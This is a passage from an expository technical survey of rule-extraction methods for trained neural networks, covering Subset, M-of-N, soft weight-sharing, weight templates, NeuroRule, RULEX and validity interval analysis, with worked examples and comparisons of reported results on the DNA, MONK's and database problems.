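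Towell and Shavlik measured that agreement for Subset on two problems from molecular biology. The first was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The data had 106 sequences, half of them promoters. The second was to find splice junctions, the boundaries between the DNA that a cell keeps and the DNA it cuts out when making a protein, in 1,000 sequences. They repeated tenfold cross-validation ten times, training on nine tenths of the data and testing on the rest.

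| Subset's results | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 322 | 364 |
| Conditions in all rules | 1,582 | 1,072 |
| Agreement with the network on training examples | 87% | 86% |
| Agreement where the network was right | 90% | 87% |
| Agreement where the network was wrong | 24% | 38% |

The last row matters most for checking a network before using it. On the promoter problem, the rules reproduced only about a quarter of the network's mistakes on the training examples, so a reader of the rules would miss most of those mistakes. On new cases, the promoter rules were about as accurate as those from three symbolic learning programs, including C4.5, but the splice-junction rules were significantly less accurate than those from every other method in the comparison.

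Subset could have done better than these figures show, because Towell and Shavlik set β_p and β_n to produce about 300 rules per problem. They noted that a closer match to the network would generally require many more. Saito and Nakano's black-box search had the same problem in 1988. Even with at most four conditions per rule, it produced more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs.

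Shortening the list of rules reduces its accuracy. Towell and Shavlik printed a reduced set of about three dozen promoter rules, which classified only 75% of the test cases correctly.

Subset could also fail on a problem that a few short rules solve. In one of the MONK's problems, which are artificial tests about 432 robots, four conjunctive rules describe the target class exactly: the head and body are both round, both square or both octagonal, or the jacket is red. Towell and Shavlik gave KBANN deliberately faulty versions of these rules and measured how many training examples it needed before the network, and the rules extracted from it, classified all 432 robots correctly. With one faulty version, the network reliably succeeded after training on half of the robots, but Subset never extracted a correct set of rules. Towell and Shavlik attribute such failures to Subset not first removing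 the network's many weak connections.

The reduced promoter list also contained m-of-n patterns that were hard to see because they were written out as separate rules. Three of the rules for the minus35 region together mean "at least 2 of these 3 conditions", and the twelve rules for the minus10 region are close to a single 3-of-7 rule. Towell and Shavlik took this as support for searching for m-of-n rules directly.

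## M-of-N rules from grouped weights

If several inputs reach a unit with the same weight, the unit's net input depends only on how many of them are on. Towell and Shavlik therefore designed their M-of-N method to work with groups of equal weights instead of single connections.

The five-input network predicts y when

6·x1 + 4·x2 + 4·x3 − 4·x5 > 9

A false x5 helps the unit exactly as much as a true x2. Adding 4 to both sides turns −4·x5 into 4·(1 − x5), which is 4 when "not x5" holds and 0 otherwise:

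6·x1 + 4·(number true among x2, x3 and not x5) > 13

If x1 is true, the other three conditions must supply more than 7, so at least two of them must hold. If x1 is false, all three together supply only 12, which is too little. The unit therefore computes "x1 and at least 2 of {x2, x3, not x5}". This single rule replaces the three that KT and Subset find.

### The six steps

Trained weights are rarely exactly equal, so the method first makes them equal. It treats every hidden and output unit as follows:

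1. Group the unit's weights. Each weight starts as its own group, and the program merges the two closest groups until no two are less than 0.25 apart.
2. Replace every weight with the average of its group.
3. Delete the groups that do not affect whether the unit is on.
4. Freeze the remaining weights and retrain the biases by backpropagation, with a steeper logistic function.
5. Write each unit as an inequality like the one above.
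6. Replace the inequality with m-of-n rules where possible.

Suppose training had left the five weights at 6.1, 4.15, 3.95, 0.2 and −4, with the same bias. In Craven's description, the grouping compares weights by absolute value, so 3.95 and −4 merge first and 4.15 then joins them. All three take an absolute value of about 4.03, while 6.1 and 0.2 stay on their own. The 0.2 is too small to matter, and the final rule is the same as before.

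Step 3 uses two tests to find groups that can be deleted. The first compares the most that a group can add with the net inputs that the other groups can produce. In one of Towell and Shavlik's examples, a unit has four weights of 1.1 and three of 6.1. If the threshold is 11, for instance, one large weight and all four small ones reach only 10.5, while two large weights alone reach 12.2. The small weights never affect whether the unit switches on, so deleting them leaves a 2-of-3 rule. The second test, which is less strict, runs the training examples through the network, sets the input from one group at a time to zero, and deletes the group if this never switches the unit on or off. This also deletes groups that matter only for inputs outside the training data, so the final rules may be invalid.

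Step 4 is necessary because averaging can change which inputs turn a unit on. Take three inputs with weights 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 and a threshold of 3.95. The last two inputs together leave the unit off, but either of the other pairs turns it on. After averaging, every pair sums to 4.0 and turns it on. No new bias can restore the difference, because with equal weights either all three pairs turn the unit on or none do. The retraining also aims to lower the error on the training examples, not to reproduce the original network's answers.

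For step 6, Towell and Shavlik give the example

5.1·(number true among B, C, D, E) + 3.5·(number true among X, Y, Z) > 10

The program finds three ways to exceed 10: at least 2 of the first group, at least 1 of the first group with 2 of the second, or all of the second. If an inequality would need more than five such rules, the program leaves it as it is.

Towell and Shavlik estimate that the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of connections per unit, whereas Subset's grows exponentially. They cannot give an exact figure because step 4 uses backpropagation. But by that step the network usually has less than a tenth of its original connections, and only the biases can change.

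### Why KBANN's weights form groups

The method needs weights that lie close to a few values, and KBANN produces them when it turns rules into a network. Each conclusion in the rules becomes a unit, and each condition becomes a connection with a large weight. If several rules share a conclusion, KBANN adds a unit for each rule, and any of these units can turn on the unit for the conclusion.

Craven gives the starting weights as about 4 and −4 for the connections that the rules specify. A rule with three required conditions becomes a unit with three weights of 4 and a threshold between 8 and 12, so the unit activates only when all three conditions hold. KBANN also adds connections with weights near 0 so that training can bring in features missing from the rules.

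The weights therefore form three groups before training begins. Towell's experiments, which Craven cites, showed that they were still fairly well grouped afterwards, probably because backpropagation changes weights in small steps and rules that are roughly right need only modest corrections. The groups do loosen, however, so the method has to average the weights in each group.

### The DNA experiments

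Towell and Shavlik tested M-of-N on the same promoter and splice-junction problems as Subset. The promoter network had 228 inputs, four for each of 57 positions in the DNA. Its starting rules came from the biological literature and described two regions where a protein binds (minus35 and minus10) and the twist of the DNA helix (conformation). These rules were so strict that they recognised none of the 53 promoters, and they scored 50% only because the other half of the examples were not promoters. The 21 starting rules for splice junctions scored 61%, also mainly by classifying examples as negative.

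The comparison included three symbolic programs. C4.5 learned from the examples alone. LINUS gave C4.5 the conclusions of the starting rules as extra features. EITHER edited the starting rules directly, but it could not handle negation, so Towell and Shavlik had results for it only on promoters.

On promoters, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate on new cases than the rules from Subset and all three symbolic programs, and they did not differ significantly from the network itself. On splice junctions, M-of-N, C4.5, LINUS and the network were statistically indistinguishable. Starting from rules and training a network therefore helped on promoters, but on splice junctions C4.5 did as well without any starting rules.

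M-of-N also agreed with the network more often than Subset did, except where the network was wrong:

| Agreement with the network on training examples | Subset, promoters | M-of-N, promoters | Subset, splice junctions | M-of-N, splice junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 87% | 99% | 86% | 93% |
| Network right | 90% | 98% | 87% | 95% |
| Network wrong | 24% | 10% | 38% | 31% |

The promoter figures for M-of-N cannot all be exact, because the overall figure should lie between the two below it. The last row is based on few cases, since the networks made few mistakes on their training examples. Even so, M-of-N reproduced only a tenth of the mistakes on promoters. M-of-N is therefore better than Subset for getting accurate rules about DNA, but no better for finding the network's faults.

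The M-of-N rule sets were much smaller than Subset's. They had fewer rules than the starting sets and about as many conditions, although Towell and Shavlik made these counts before step 6, which can increase the number of rules. A set extracted from a promoter network with about 3,000 connections had nine rules, one of which required at least 3 of 5 listed nucleotides in the minus35 region. Five of the nine were still inequalities with several weights, and Towell and Shavlik admitted that the rules were "somewhat murky".

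The extracted rules were informative to biologists. The starting rules required every listed nucleotide to match, but the extracted rules tolerated mismatches and showed which substitutions ruled a region out. The extracted set also left out the conformation rules. EITHER dropped these rules too, and LINUS seldom used them, so Towell and Shavlik concluded that the DNA outside the two binding regions mattered less than the theory had suggested.

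### Rules that outperform their network

On splice junctions, the M-of-N rules scored slightly higher on new cases than the networks they came from. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental features of its training examples. Deleting small groups of weights removes some of these features. The promoter rules had also scored higher than their network in earlier tests, but when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, the network improved, the rules did about as well as before, and their advantage disappeared.

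The MONK's problems gave further support. In the second of these, a robot belongs to the target class if exactly two of its six features have their first value. Expressing this takes 15 conjunctive rules of six conditions each, but only two m-of-n conditions, at least 2 of the six and not at least 3. Towell and Shavlik again started KBANN from faulty rules. When the network could learn the problem, M-of-N needed fewer training examples than the network in all but one case, and it always recovered the correct rules for the second problem. But with 7 of the 15 faulty rule sets for the second problem, the network could not learn even its training examples, and extraction could rarely make up for that.

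### Soft weight-sharing for ordinary networks

M-of-N depends on having existing rules to set the network's starting weights, and many subjects have none. If the starting weights are random, nothing in ordinary training pushes them into groups. According to Craven, Towell found in 1991 that M-of-N did not extract small, accurate rule sets from such networks.

Craven and Shavlik (1993), in *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, responded by changing the training. They used soft weight-sharing, which Nowlan and Hinton had developed to improve accuracy on new cases. It treats the weights as draws from a few bell curves and penalises weights that fit none of them well. Training minimises the cost

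C = λE − Σ_i log Σ_j π_j p_j(w_i)

Here E is the usual error, λ sets its importance relative to the penalty, p_j(w_i) is the height of curve j at weight w_i, and π_j is the share of curve j in the mixture. The penalty pulls each weight towards the mean μ_j of each curve with a force of

r_j(w_i) · (μ_j − w_i) / σ_j²

where σ_j² is the variance of the curve and r_j(w_i) is the probability that the weight belongs to it. If two equally common curves have means of 0 and 4 and standard deviations of 0.5, a weight of 3.5 almost certainly belongs to the second. The pull towards 4 is then 0.5/0.25 = 2. A narrower curve would pull harder. Training adjusts the curves along with the weights, so nobody has to choose the groups in advance.

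Standard soft weight-sharing groups the weights of the whole network together. M-of-N needs groups within each unit, so Craven gave every hidden and output unit its own five curves. He tested this version, MofN-sws, on promoters and on NETtalk, a problem with five classes about the pronunciation of English words:

| | Accuracy, NETtalk | Accuracy, promoters | Rules (conditions), NETtalk | Rules (conditions), promoters |
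|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | 87.0% | 92.1% | – | – |
| MofN-sws | 83.0% | 88.9% | 17.5 (616) | 8.2 (120) |
| C4.5 rules | 79.9% | 86.5% | 233.5 (467) | 23.2 (47) |

(For the 616 conditions, Craven's main comparison gives 662, but the saving of 108 conditions that he reports for soft weight-sharing fits only the lower number.)

The extracted rules were significantly more accurate than C4.5's on both problems, though significantly less accurate than the network on NETtalk. They were also far longer, averaging about 35 conditions per rule on NETtalk, against two for C4.5. The 17 extracted NETtalk rules are probably no easier to understand than C4.5's 233 short ones. On new cases, the extracted rules agreed with the network 91.5% of the time on NETtalk and 89.3% on promoters.

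Craven then extracted rules from networks trained without soft weight-sharing. To his surprise, the promoter results were essentially the same. On NETtalk, accuracy was 83.1% without soft weight-sharing and 83.0% with it, and the technique's only clear benefit was to shorten the rules by 15%. The lack of natural weight groups was therefore a smaller obstacle than Towell's results had suggested, at least on these two problems. Craven does not explain why his results differed from Towell's. He came to prefer his later method, TREPAN, which puts m-of-n tests inside decision trees.

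### Weight templates

Another solution starts from the possible rules and finds the one that the weights most resemble. A weight template is a pattern of weights that corresponds to one rule and has an adjustable scale, φ. If each input is 0 or 1, the template for "a or b" has two weights of φ and a bias of −0.5φ. For "a and b", the weights are the same but the bias is −1.5φ.

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky used templates during training in *Rule Induction through Integrated Symbolic and Subsymbolic Processing*. Their network, RuleNet, learned to rewrite strings of four symbols, for example by swapping two symbols if the first belonged to a certain category. After every few hundred or few thousand passes through the data, the program replaced the learned weights with the nearest templates, added room for another rule and continued training. On four test problems, RuleNet trained on about 5%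 of the possible strings and rewrote all the test strings correctly, while a standard network got between 7% and 35% right. But the problems used exactly the kind of rules that RuleNet's templates could express, and its architecture was built for them, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary networks.

In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer applied templates to ordinary units after training. They coded false and true inputs as −1 and 1. The template for an m-of-n rule then has n weights of p or −p, zeros elsewhere and a bias of (1 + n − 2m)p. The net input is p when exactly m conditions hold and −p when m − 1 hold.

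A unit with k inputs has 2k · 3^(k−1) possible m-of-n rules, which comes to 393,660 for ten inputs and more than 46 billion for twenty. Alexander proved that almost all of them can be ignored. For each choice of m and n, only the template that uses the n largest weights, with their actual signs, can be the nearest. The sign of the unit's bias then excludes about half of the choices. This leaves 30 templates for ten inputs and 110 for twenty, a number that grows with the square of k. For each template, the best scale is

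p* = (sum of the n largest |w_j| + (1 + n − 2m)b) / (n + (1 + n − 2m)²)

where b is the unit's bias. The program chooses the template with the smallest distance from the actual weights and bias, and it needs no training examples to do so.

With inputs of −1 and 1, the five-input network has weights 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2 and a bias of −4. Only nine templates remain, and the two nearest both use x1, x2, x3 and not x5:

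| Rule for y | Squared distance | Inputs on which rule and network agree |
|---|---|---|
| all 4 conditions | 3.08 | 26 of 32 |
| at least 3 of the 4 | 3.20 | 30 of 32 |
| x1 and at least 2 of the other 3 | 0.64 | 32 of 32 |

The method compares weights, and closer weights do not guarantee closer answers, so it would choose the first rule although the second agrees with the network more often. The exact rule in the last row is not a simple m-of-n rule. Its distance comes from a template with a weight of 2p for x1, weights of size p for the other three conditions and a bias of −2p. Alexander and Mozer also describe a wider search that includes rules of this form and requires 150 templates for ten inputs and 1,250 for twenty.

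On new cases from two real problems, Alexander and Mozer's rules were about as accurate as the networks. The rules scored 95.9% and the networks 95.7% at predicting the party of members of Congress from their votes. At diagnosing breast tumours, the rules scored 95.2% and the networks 95.8%. On promoters, the rules scored only 87.6%, against 94.2% for the network. Alexander and Mozer compare this result with 93–96% for Towell and Shavlik in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, and accept that M-of-N will usually be more accurate. But they think its weighted inequalities can be hard to interpret and too detailed for readers who want an abstract description. Their promoter description was a single rule that required at least 5 of 13 listed nucleotides.

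## NeuroRule, RULEX and networks prepared for extraction

*NeuroRule* (Lu, Setiono and Liu, 1995) groups the activation values that a hidden unit produces, whereas M-of-N groups the weights that enter a unit. KT and Subset treat each unit as either on or off, which causes errors when its activation falls in between. NeuroRule instead gives each hidden unit a short list of values, with as many as the network needs to keep its accuracy. *NeuroRule* applies the method to databases, where a user can also turn an explicit rule into a query and retrieve every matching record.

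The method has six steps:

1. Train a network with one hidden layer, using a penalty that shrinks unnecessary weights.
2. Remove connections and retrain, for as long as the accuracy stays acceptable.
3. Cluster each hidden unit's activations into a few values.
4. Tabulate the network's output for every combination of these values.
5. Find rules that reproduce the table, and rules that give each hidden value in terms of the inputs.
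6. Substitute the second set of rules into the first.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, lists steps 3 to 6, which are called RX, as decompositional.

### Shrinking and removing weights

Training minimises the usual error plus the penalty

P = ε₁ Σ βw² / (1 + βw²) + ε₂ Σ w²

where both sums run over all the weights and ε₁, ε₂ and β are positive constants. With β = 1, a weight of 0.5 adds 0.2 to the first sum and a weight of 3 adds 0.9. Reducing each of them by 0.25 saves 0.14 on the small weight but only 0.02 on the large one. The first sum therefore pushes small weights to zero and has little effect on large ones, while the second stops the large ones from growing too far.

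The pruning test uses a weight w from an input to a hidden unit and a weight v from that hidden unit to an output unit. A case counts as correctly classified only if each output activation is within a margin η₁ of its target, which is 0 or 1. The user also picks a second margin, η₂, such that η₁ + η₂ is below 0.5. The program removes w if |v·w| is at most 4η₂ for every output unit, and removes v if |v| is at most 4η₂. If no connection qualifies, it removes the w with the smallest product |v·w|.

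The factor of 4 comes from the logistic function, whose slope never exceeds 1/4. Removing w changes the output unit's net input by at most |v·w|, so the output activation moves by at most η₂. A case within η₁ of its target then stays on the correct side of 0.5. With η₁ = 0.35 and η₂ = 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.15 followed by a weight of 2 gives a product of 0.3, which is below the limit of 0.4.

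This guarantee covers one removal at a time, but the program removes all the qualifying connections in a round before it retrains, so their small effects can add up to a large one. In practice, the retraining and the check that follows it protect the accuracy.

### From activations to rules

A small network with three on-off inputs and two hidden units shows the remaining steps. As in NeuroRule, the hidden units use the hyperbolic tangent as their transfer function, so their activations range from −1 to 1. Unit h1 has weights of 3.1 from x1 and 2.9 from x2, and unit h2 has a weight of 6 from x3. Both have a bias of −3. The output unit has weights of 4 from h1 and 2 from h2 and no bias. The network predicts y if the output unit's activation exceeds 0.5.

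The activation of h1 is −0.995 if x1 and x2 are both false, −0.10 if only x2 is true, 0.10 if only x1 is true, and 0.995 if both are true. The clustering program takes such values one by one, adding each to the nearest cluster if it lies within a chosen tolerance and otherwise starting a new cluster. It then replaces the values in each cluster with their average. If every input combination occurs once and the tolerance is 0.6, h1 ends up with three values, close to −1, 0 and 1, and h2 with two, close to −1 and 1.

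The program then replaces the real activations with the cluster values and checks the network's accuracy. If the accuracy is too low, the program repeats the clustering with a smaller tolerance. A tolerance of 0.9 would fail this check. If the activations were clustered in the order above, −0.10 would join −0.995, and 0.995 would join 0.10. h1 would then have only two values, about −0.55 and 0.55, and the network would misclassify two of the eight inputs.

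With the three values for h1, the table has six rows:

| h1 | h2 | Net input of the output unit | Output activation | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −6 | 0.00 | not y |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0.12 | not y |
| 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.12 | not y |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | y |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | 0.88 | y |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.00 | y |

Two rules reproduce it: "y if h1 = 1" and "y if h1 = 0 and h2 = 1". The hidden values in these rules depend on the inputs as follows:

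- h1 = 1 if x1 and x2
- h1 = 0 if x1 and not x2
- h1 = 0 if x2 and not x1
- h2 = 1 if x3

Substitution gives "y if x1 and x2", "y if x1 and not x2 and x3" and "y if x2 and not x1 and x3". The negated conditions are unnecessary because the first rule already covers the cases they exclude. Without them, y is true exactly when at least 2 of the 3 inputs are true, which is the function the network computes.

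On/off rules could not have expressed this, because either way of classifying the middle value of h1 causes errors. Counting it as "off" misclassifies the two inputs where x3 is true and exactly one of x1 and x2 is true, and counting it as "on" misclassifies the two where x3 is false and exactly one of x1 and x2 is true.

The tables limit the method to small networks. Ten hidden units with three values each would give 59,049 rows, and a hidden unit with n on-off inputs has 2^n input patterns to go through. Pruning reduces both numbers. If a hidden unit still has too many inputs, Lu and colleagues split it by training a new network, with its own hidden layer, to predict the unit's discrete value for each training case. They then prune that network and extract rules from it. They needed this for a genetics problem with 60 attributes. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks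 by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, repeated the splitting until every hidden unit had few inputs, and reported reasonably compact and accurate rules for problems from molecular biology and signal processing. But after a split, the rules for the unit describe its replacement, which only has to match the unit on the training cases.

Craven adds that the search for rules starts from training examples and may therefore miss some of the rules that describe a unit.

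### The database experiments

Lu and colleagues tested NeuroRule on artificial records of people, with nine attributes such as age, salary, commission and make of car. Database researchers had already published ten functions that sort such records into Group A and Group B. Lu and colleagues left out two because nearly all the records fell into one group. For each of the other eight, they generated 1,000 training and 1,000 test records.

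Function 2 puts a person in Group A if one of these conditions holds:

- age under 40 and salary from 50,000 to 100,000
- age from 40 to 59 and salary from 75,000 to 125,000
- age 60 or over and salary from 25,000 to 75,000

The network received each number as a row of on-off inputs, one per threshold, each switched on if the number reaches its threshold. A salary of 60,000, for instance, switches on the inputs for 25,000 and 50,000 but not 75,000. This gave 86 inputs, plus a constant input for the biases, with four hidden and two output units. Lu and colleagues count 386 connections, although their formula gives 4 × (87 + 2) = 356. Pruning left 17 connections, seven inputs and three hidden units.

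The three hidden units had three, two and three activation values, so the table had 18 rows, five of them for Group A. Three rules covered those five rows. After the substitution, Lu and colleagues discarded one candidate rule because it required an age both under 40 and at least 60. The four remaining rules, with Group B as the default, are equivalent to Function 2, though one is redundant as printed. C4.5's rule generator produced 18 rules from the same data, eight for Group A and ten for Group B. Some of them used the value of the person's house or the size of a loan, which Function 2 does not use.

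The results for accuracy are less one-sided:

| Function | Pruned network, training | Pruned network, test | C4.5, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.1% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 100.0% | 99.1% |
| 4 | 90.6% | 92.9% | 89.7% |
| 5 | 90.4% | 93.1% | 94.4% |
| 6 | 90.1% | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| 7 | 91.9% | 91.4% | 93.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 90.9% | 91.8% |

Lu and colleagues claim that their extracted rules usually make fewer errors than those from decision-tree methods. The table does not support this, because it gives the accuracy of the pruned networks, not of the rules. Even the networks were more accurate than C4.5 on only three of the eight functions, and they were less accurate on four.

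NeuroRule's advantage over C4.5 in the number of rules also needs qualifying, because the neatness of its rules came partly from how Lu and colleagues coded the data. They cut salary into steps of 25,000 and age into steps of 10 years, and every boundary in Function 2 falls on one of these steps. C4.5 had to find the boundaries itself and produced values such as 98,469 and 51,638.

Function 4 adds the level of education to age and salary. For Group A, NeuroRule produced five rules and C4.5 produced ten. In a test on 10,000 records, two of NeuroRule's rules were always right, and the other three were right for between 78% and 92% of the cases they covered. One of the three, for instance, lacks a lower salary limit of 25,000, so it wrongly includes some people who earn less. Comparing the rules with the function shows that they also miss two groups entirely: people under 40 with little education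 who earn between 25,000 and 50,000, and people aged 40 to 59 with the lowest or highest level of education who earn between 100,000 and 125,000. These groups make up about 5% of the records. Counting both the omissions and the wrong inclusions, the rules should be right about 92% of the time, close to the pruned network's 92.9%. Most of the errors on this problem therefore seem to come from the pruned network rather than the extraction.

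### RULEX

RULEX, by Andrews and Geva, goes further in preparing the network and makes a search for rules unnecessary. Each hidden unit responds to one region of the input space, and the region's boundaries are the conditions of a rule. *Understanding the data* describes the building block as a ridge, a combination of logistic functions of a single input. For age, a suitable ridge is

r(age) = σ(age − 40) − σ(age − 60)

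where σ is the logistic function. The ridge is close to 1 at age 50, exactly halfway up at 40 and 60, and close to 0 at 30 and 70. A second ridge can do the same for salaries between 75,000 and 125,000. The sum of the two ridges is about 2 where both are high, about 1 where only one is, and about 0 elsewhere. A unit that switches on when the sum exceeds 1.5 is therefore active only inside a rectangle, which translates into "if age is between 40 and 60 and salary is between 75,000 and 125,000, then Group A". This is the middle condition of Function 2. If the ridge for some input covers that input's whole range, the rule can leave the input out.

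Ordinary backpropagation could move the two halves of a ridge independently and destroy its shape, so Andrews and Geva trained their networks with a constrained version that keeps some weights fixed. The translation also works in reverse, so a user can insert a known rule as a hidden unit and refine its boundaries by training. RULEX accepts both continuous and discrete inputs, whereas KT needs discrete ones. Craven mentions a similar 1992 method by Tresp and Hollatz for hidden units whose response follows a bell curve around a centre.

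A network whose hidden units each cover a rectangle cannot represent some classes compactly. For example, the class of points with x1 + x2 > 1 has a diagonal boundary, which one ordinary unit can represent exactly. Rectangles can only approximate this boundary with a staircase, and each additional step needs another hidden unit and another rule.

### Craven's objection to special training

Craven's objection that special training avoids the problem rests on three premises:

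1. The method works only if the network has a special architecture or training procedure.
2. Such a network will probably have a different inductive bias from a standard one. The inductive bias is the learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well.
3. On some problems, the standard network has the more suitable bias.

If all three hold, then on those problems the extracted rules explain a different network from the one that people wanted to understand.

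The first premise is true of both methods as published. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, a review of 89 papers, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) call such methods "constrained". The first premise also applies to M-of-N when it relies on KBANN or soft weight-sharing. The second premise is plausible for NeuroRule, whose penalty favours functions of few inputs, and for RULEX, which favours rectangles. Whether the third holds depends on the problem. In the DNA networks of Towell and Shavlik, many small weights together affected the output, and a penalty on small weights works against such a solution.

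Defenders of pruning can reply that it often costs no accuracy, in which case the difference in bias does little harm. Setiono and Liu (1995), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Rule Extraction*, report that their rules preserve the high accuracy of the original networks. NeuroRule's results support this for Functions 1 to 3, where the pruned networks classified every test record correctly, but not for the other five functions. Lu and colleagues pruned each network until further pruning would have pushed its accuracy below 90%, and these five networks finished with training accuracies between 90.1% and 91.9%. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the networks were more accurate before pruning, but do not say by how much. They suggest a higher threshold for users who need more accuracy, and warn that the rules may then become more complex.

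Even equal accuracy would not fully answer Craven, because it does not guarantee fidelity. If the original network is right on 95% of cases and the pruned one on 91%, they may disagree on anywhere from 4% to 14% of cases. NeuroRule checks the network after pruning and again after clustering, but both checks compare it with the correct classes, not with the original network. Lu and colleagues do not report any measure of fidelity to the original network.

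How much this matters depends on what the rules are for. Zhou distinguishes rule extraction using neural networks, which aims to produce an accurate and readable classifier, from rule extraction for neural networks, which aims to show how a given network works. He would ignore fidelity when judging the first and accuracy when judging the second. Craven's objection matters little to a database user who wants good rules and does not need to understand a particular network. For that user, the main question is whether NeuroRule's rules are better than C4.5's. The objection still applies for an engineer who has to check a network already in use, because the engineer cannot replace that network with a pruned one.

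### Clustering activations without preparation

The special training would be optional if clustering worked as well on ordinary networks. In *Rule Extraction from Neural Networks in Data Mining Applications*, Hruschka and Ebecken (1998) tried a modified version of RX on networks they trained with a commercial package, and they describe no weight penalty or pruning of connections. They clustered the activations separately for each class and wrote one rule per class.

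| Problem | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers | 98% | 97% |
| Fog at Rio de Janeiro airport, wet or dry | 89% | 80% |
| Diabetes | 83% on test cases | 41% |

The diabetes rules were less accurate than always answering "no", which would have been right for the 65% of people in the data who did not have diabetes. Hruschka and Ebecken attribute this to distributed representations. The activations for the two classes overlapped in each of the eight hidden units, so no single unit's range of values separated the classes.

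This is only indirect evidence about NeuroRule. The modified algorithm set its tolerance from the standard deviation of the activations, and its published steps do not include NeuroRule's check that reduces the tolerance when accuracy falls. The clustering, rather than the unprepared networks, may therefore explain some of the failure. In another trial that supports this, Hruschka and Ebecken trained another diabetes network, with three hidden units and an accuracy of 78% on test cases, and gave its hidden activations to a decision-tree program instead of clustering them. The resulting rule had only two conditions, with "not diabetes" as the default, and classified 76.3% of the cases correctly. However, each condition sets a limit on a weighted sum of five medical measurements, which a doctor would still have to interpret.

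## Validity interval analysis

Hruschka and Ebecken could not write good diabetes rules from single hidden units because the two classes overlapped in every unit. A rule that links the inputs directly to the class avoids this problem, but it has to be checked against the whole network. One line of arithmetic was enough to check each rule for the five-input network, but a network with hidden units requires more. If the inputs are real numbers, the rule covers infinitely many cases, which makes it impossible to test them all. Thrun's validity interval analysis (VIA) can prove some rules for every input they cover. Two earlier tests attempted the same check, but one accepts false rules and the other rejects many true ones.

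### Saito and Nakano's two-input test

Saito and Nakano's 1988 test accepts a rule if the network predicts the class when only the required features are on and does not predict it when the forbidden features are on too.

Suppose an output unit has a weight of 4 from x1, a weight of −3 from each of x2, x3 and x4, and a bias of −2. The candidate rule is "if x1 and not x2 and not x3, then y".

| Inputs that are on | Net input | Network's class | Does the rule cover this input? |
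|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 2 | y | yes |
| x1, x2, x3 | −4 | not y | no |
| x1, x4 | −1 | not y | yes |

The test uses the top two rows and accepts the rule. The bottom row is a counterexample, which the test misses because it leaves every feature not in the rule at 0. The rule covers only one of the two tested inputs.

Saito and Nakano also restricted the search to combinations of conditions that occur in the training data. As Craven explains, if no training example has both x1 and x2 true, the search skips any rule that requires both. This saves time, but it leaves out the unusual inputs that an engineer might most want to check.

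Baron describes a related procedure for real-valued inputs, the RN method. It starts from a training example of one class and changes one input at a time to find the range over which the network's answer stays the same. The ranges together form a box, which becomes a rule. If the box contains training examples that the network assigns to another class, the method builds boxes around them in the same way and subtracts these from the rule.

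The ranges guarantee the network's prediction only when one input changes from the starting example and the others stay fixed, not throughout the box. Take a network with two inputs between 0 and 1 that predicts y when x1 + x2 is at most 1. From the point (0.2, 0.2), each input can vary from 0 to 0.8 while the other stays fixed. The resulting box includes (0.7, 0.7), where the network does not predict y, and the rule is wrong on 28% of the box's area. The subtraction helps only if the training data include examples from the part where the rule is wrong.

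### Gallant's interval test

Gallant's approach began with a medical expert system, which had to draw conclusions while some of a patient's symptoms were still unknown. Baron describes how it handles a single unit. Each input has the value 1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown, and the unit's answer is certain if

|Σ_(known j) w_j u_j| > Σ_(unknown j) |w_j|

where u_j is the value of input j. The left side is the size of the evidence so far, and the right side is the most that the missing inputs could add or take away. If the evidence is too small, the system asks the user for another value. It can also explain a conclusion by listing the inputs that support it, starting with the largest weight, until the listed ones outweigh all the others.

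The five-input network takes inputs of −1 or 1 and has weights of 3, 2, 2, 0 and −2. Its bias is −4 and counts as known. If x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false, the evidence is 3 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 3. The unknown x3 and x4 can change this by at most 2, so the unit is certainly on. If x5 is also unknown, the evidence falls to 1 and the possible change rises to 4, so the unit could be on or off. Both results agree with the earlier check of the same rules.

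In 1993 Gallant extended this reasoning to whole networks. According to Craven, Gallant's test lets every input that the rule does not mention take any allowable value, calculates the range of possible activations for each hidden unit, and uses these ranges to find a range for the output. The test accepts the rule if the whole output range belongs to the rule's class. It never accepts an invalid rule, but it may reject a valid one because it treats the hidden units as independent.

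Validity interval analysis can fail to confirm a correct rule because it bounds each hidden unit separately. For example, suppose a network has one input, x, between −2 and 2, and two hidden units, h1 = σ(x) and h2 = σ(−x), where σ is the logistic function. The output unit's net input is h1 + h2 − 0.9, and the network predicts y when this is positive. Since σ(x) + σ(−x) is always 1, the net input is always 0.1 and the network always predicts y. But each hidden unit ranges from 0.119 to 0.881, so bounding them separately gives a net input between −0.66 and 0.86, and the test cannot confirm the rule "always y". The net input could reach −0.66 only if h1 and h2 were both at their lowest, which no x allows.

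### Proving a rule by contradiction

Thrun gives every unit a validity interval, a range within which its activation must lie. A logistic unit about which nothing is known has the interval [0, 1]. To test the rule "if the input lies in region R, then y", the method gives the input units the intervals that define R, and the output unit the interval that means "not y", such as [0, 0.5]. It then tries to show that no input can satisfy all the intervals. If it succeeds, the rule has no counterexample and is valid.

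The method works on two neighbouring layers at a time. Let l_k and u_k be the limits on the activation a_k of unit k in the lower layer, and L_i and U_i the limits on the net input of unit i in the upper layer. Then

l_k ≤ a_k ≤ u_k for every lower unit k

L_i ≤ Σ_k w_ik a_k + θ_i ≤ U_i for every upper unit i

Because the logistic function always rises, any limit on an upper unit's activation converts into a limit on its net input. An activation of at most 0.5, for example, means a net input of at most 0. All the constraints are then linear, so linear programming, a standard technique for finding the largest or smallest value of a weighted sum under such constraints, can tighten the limits:

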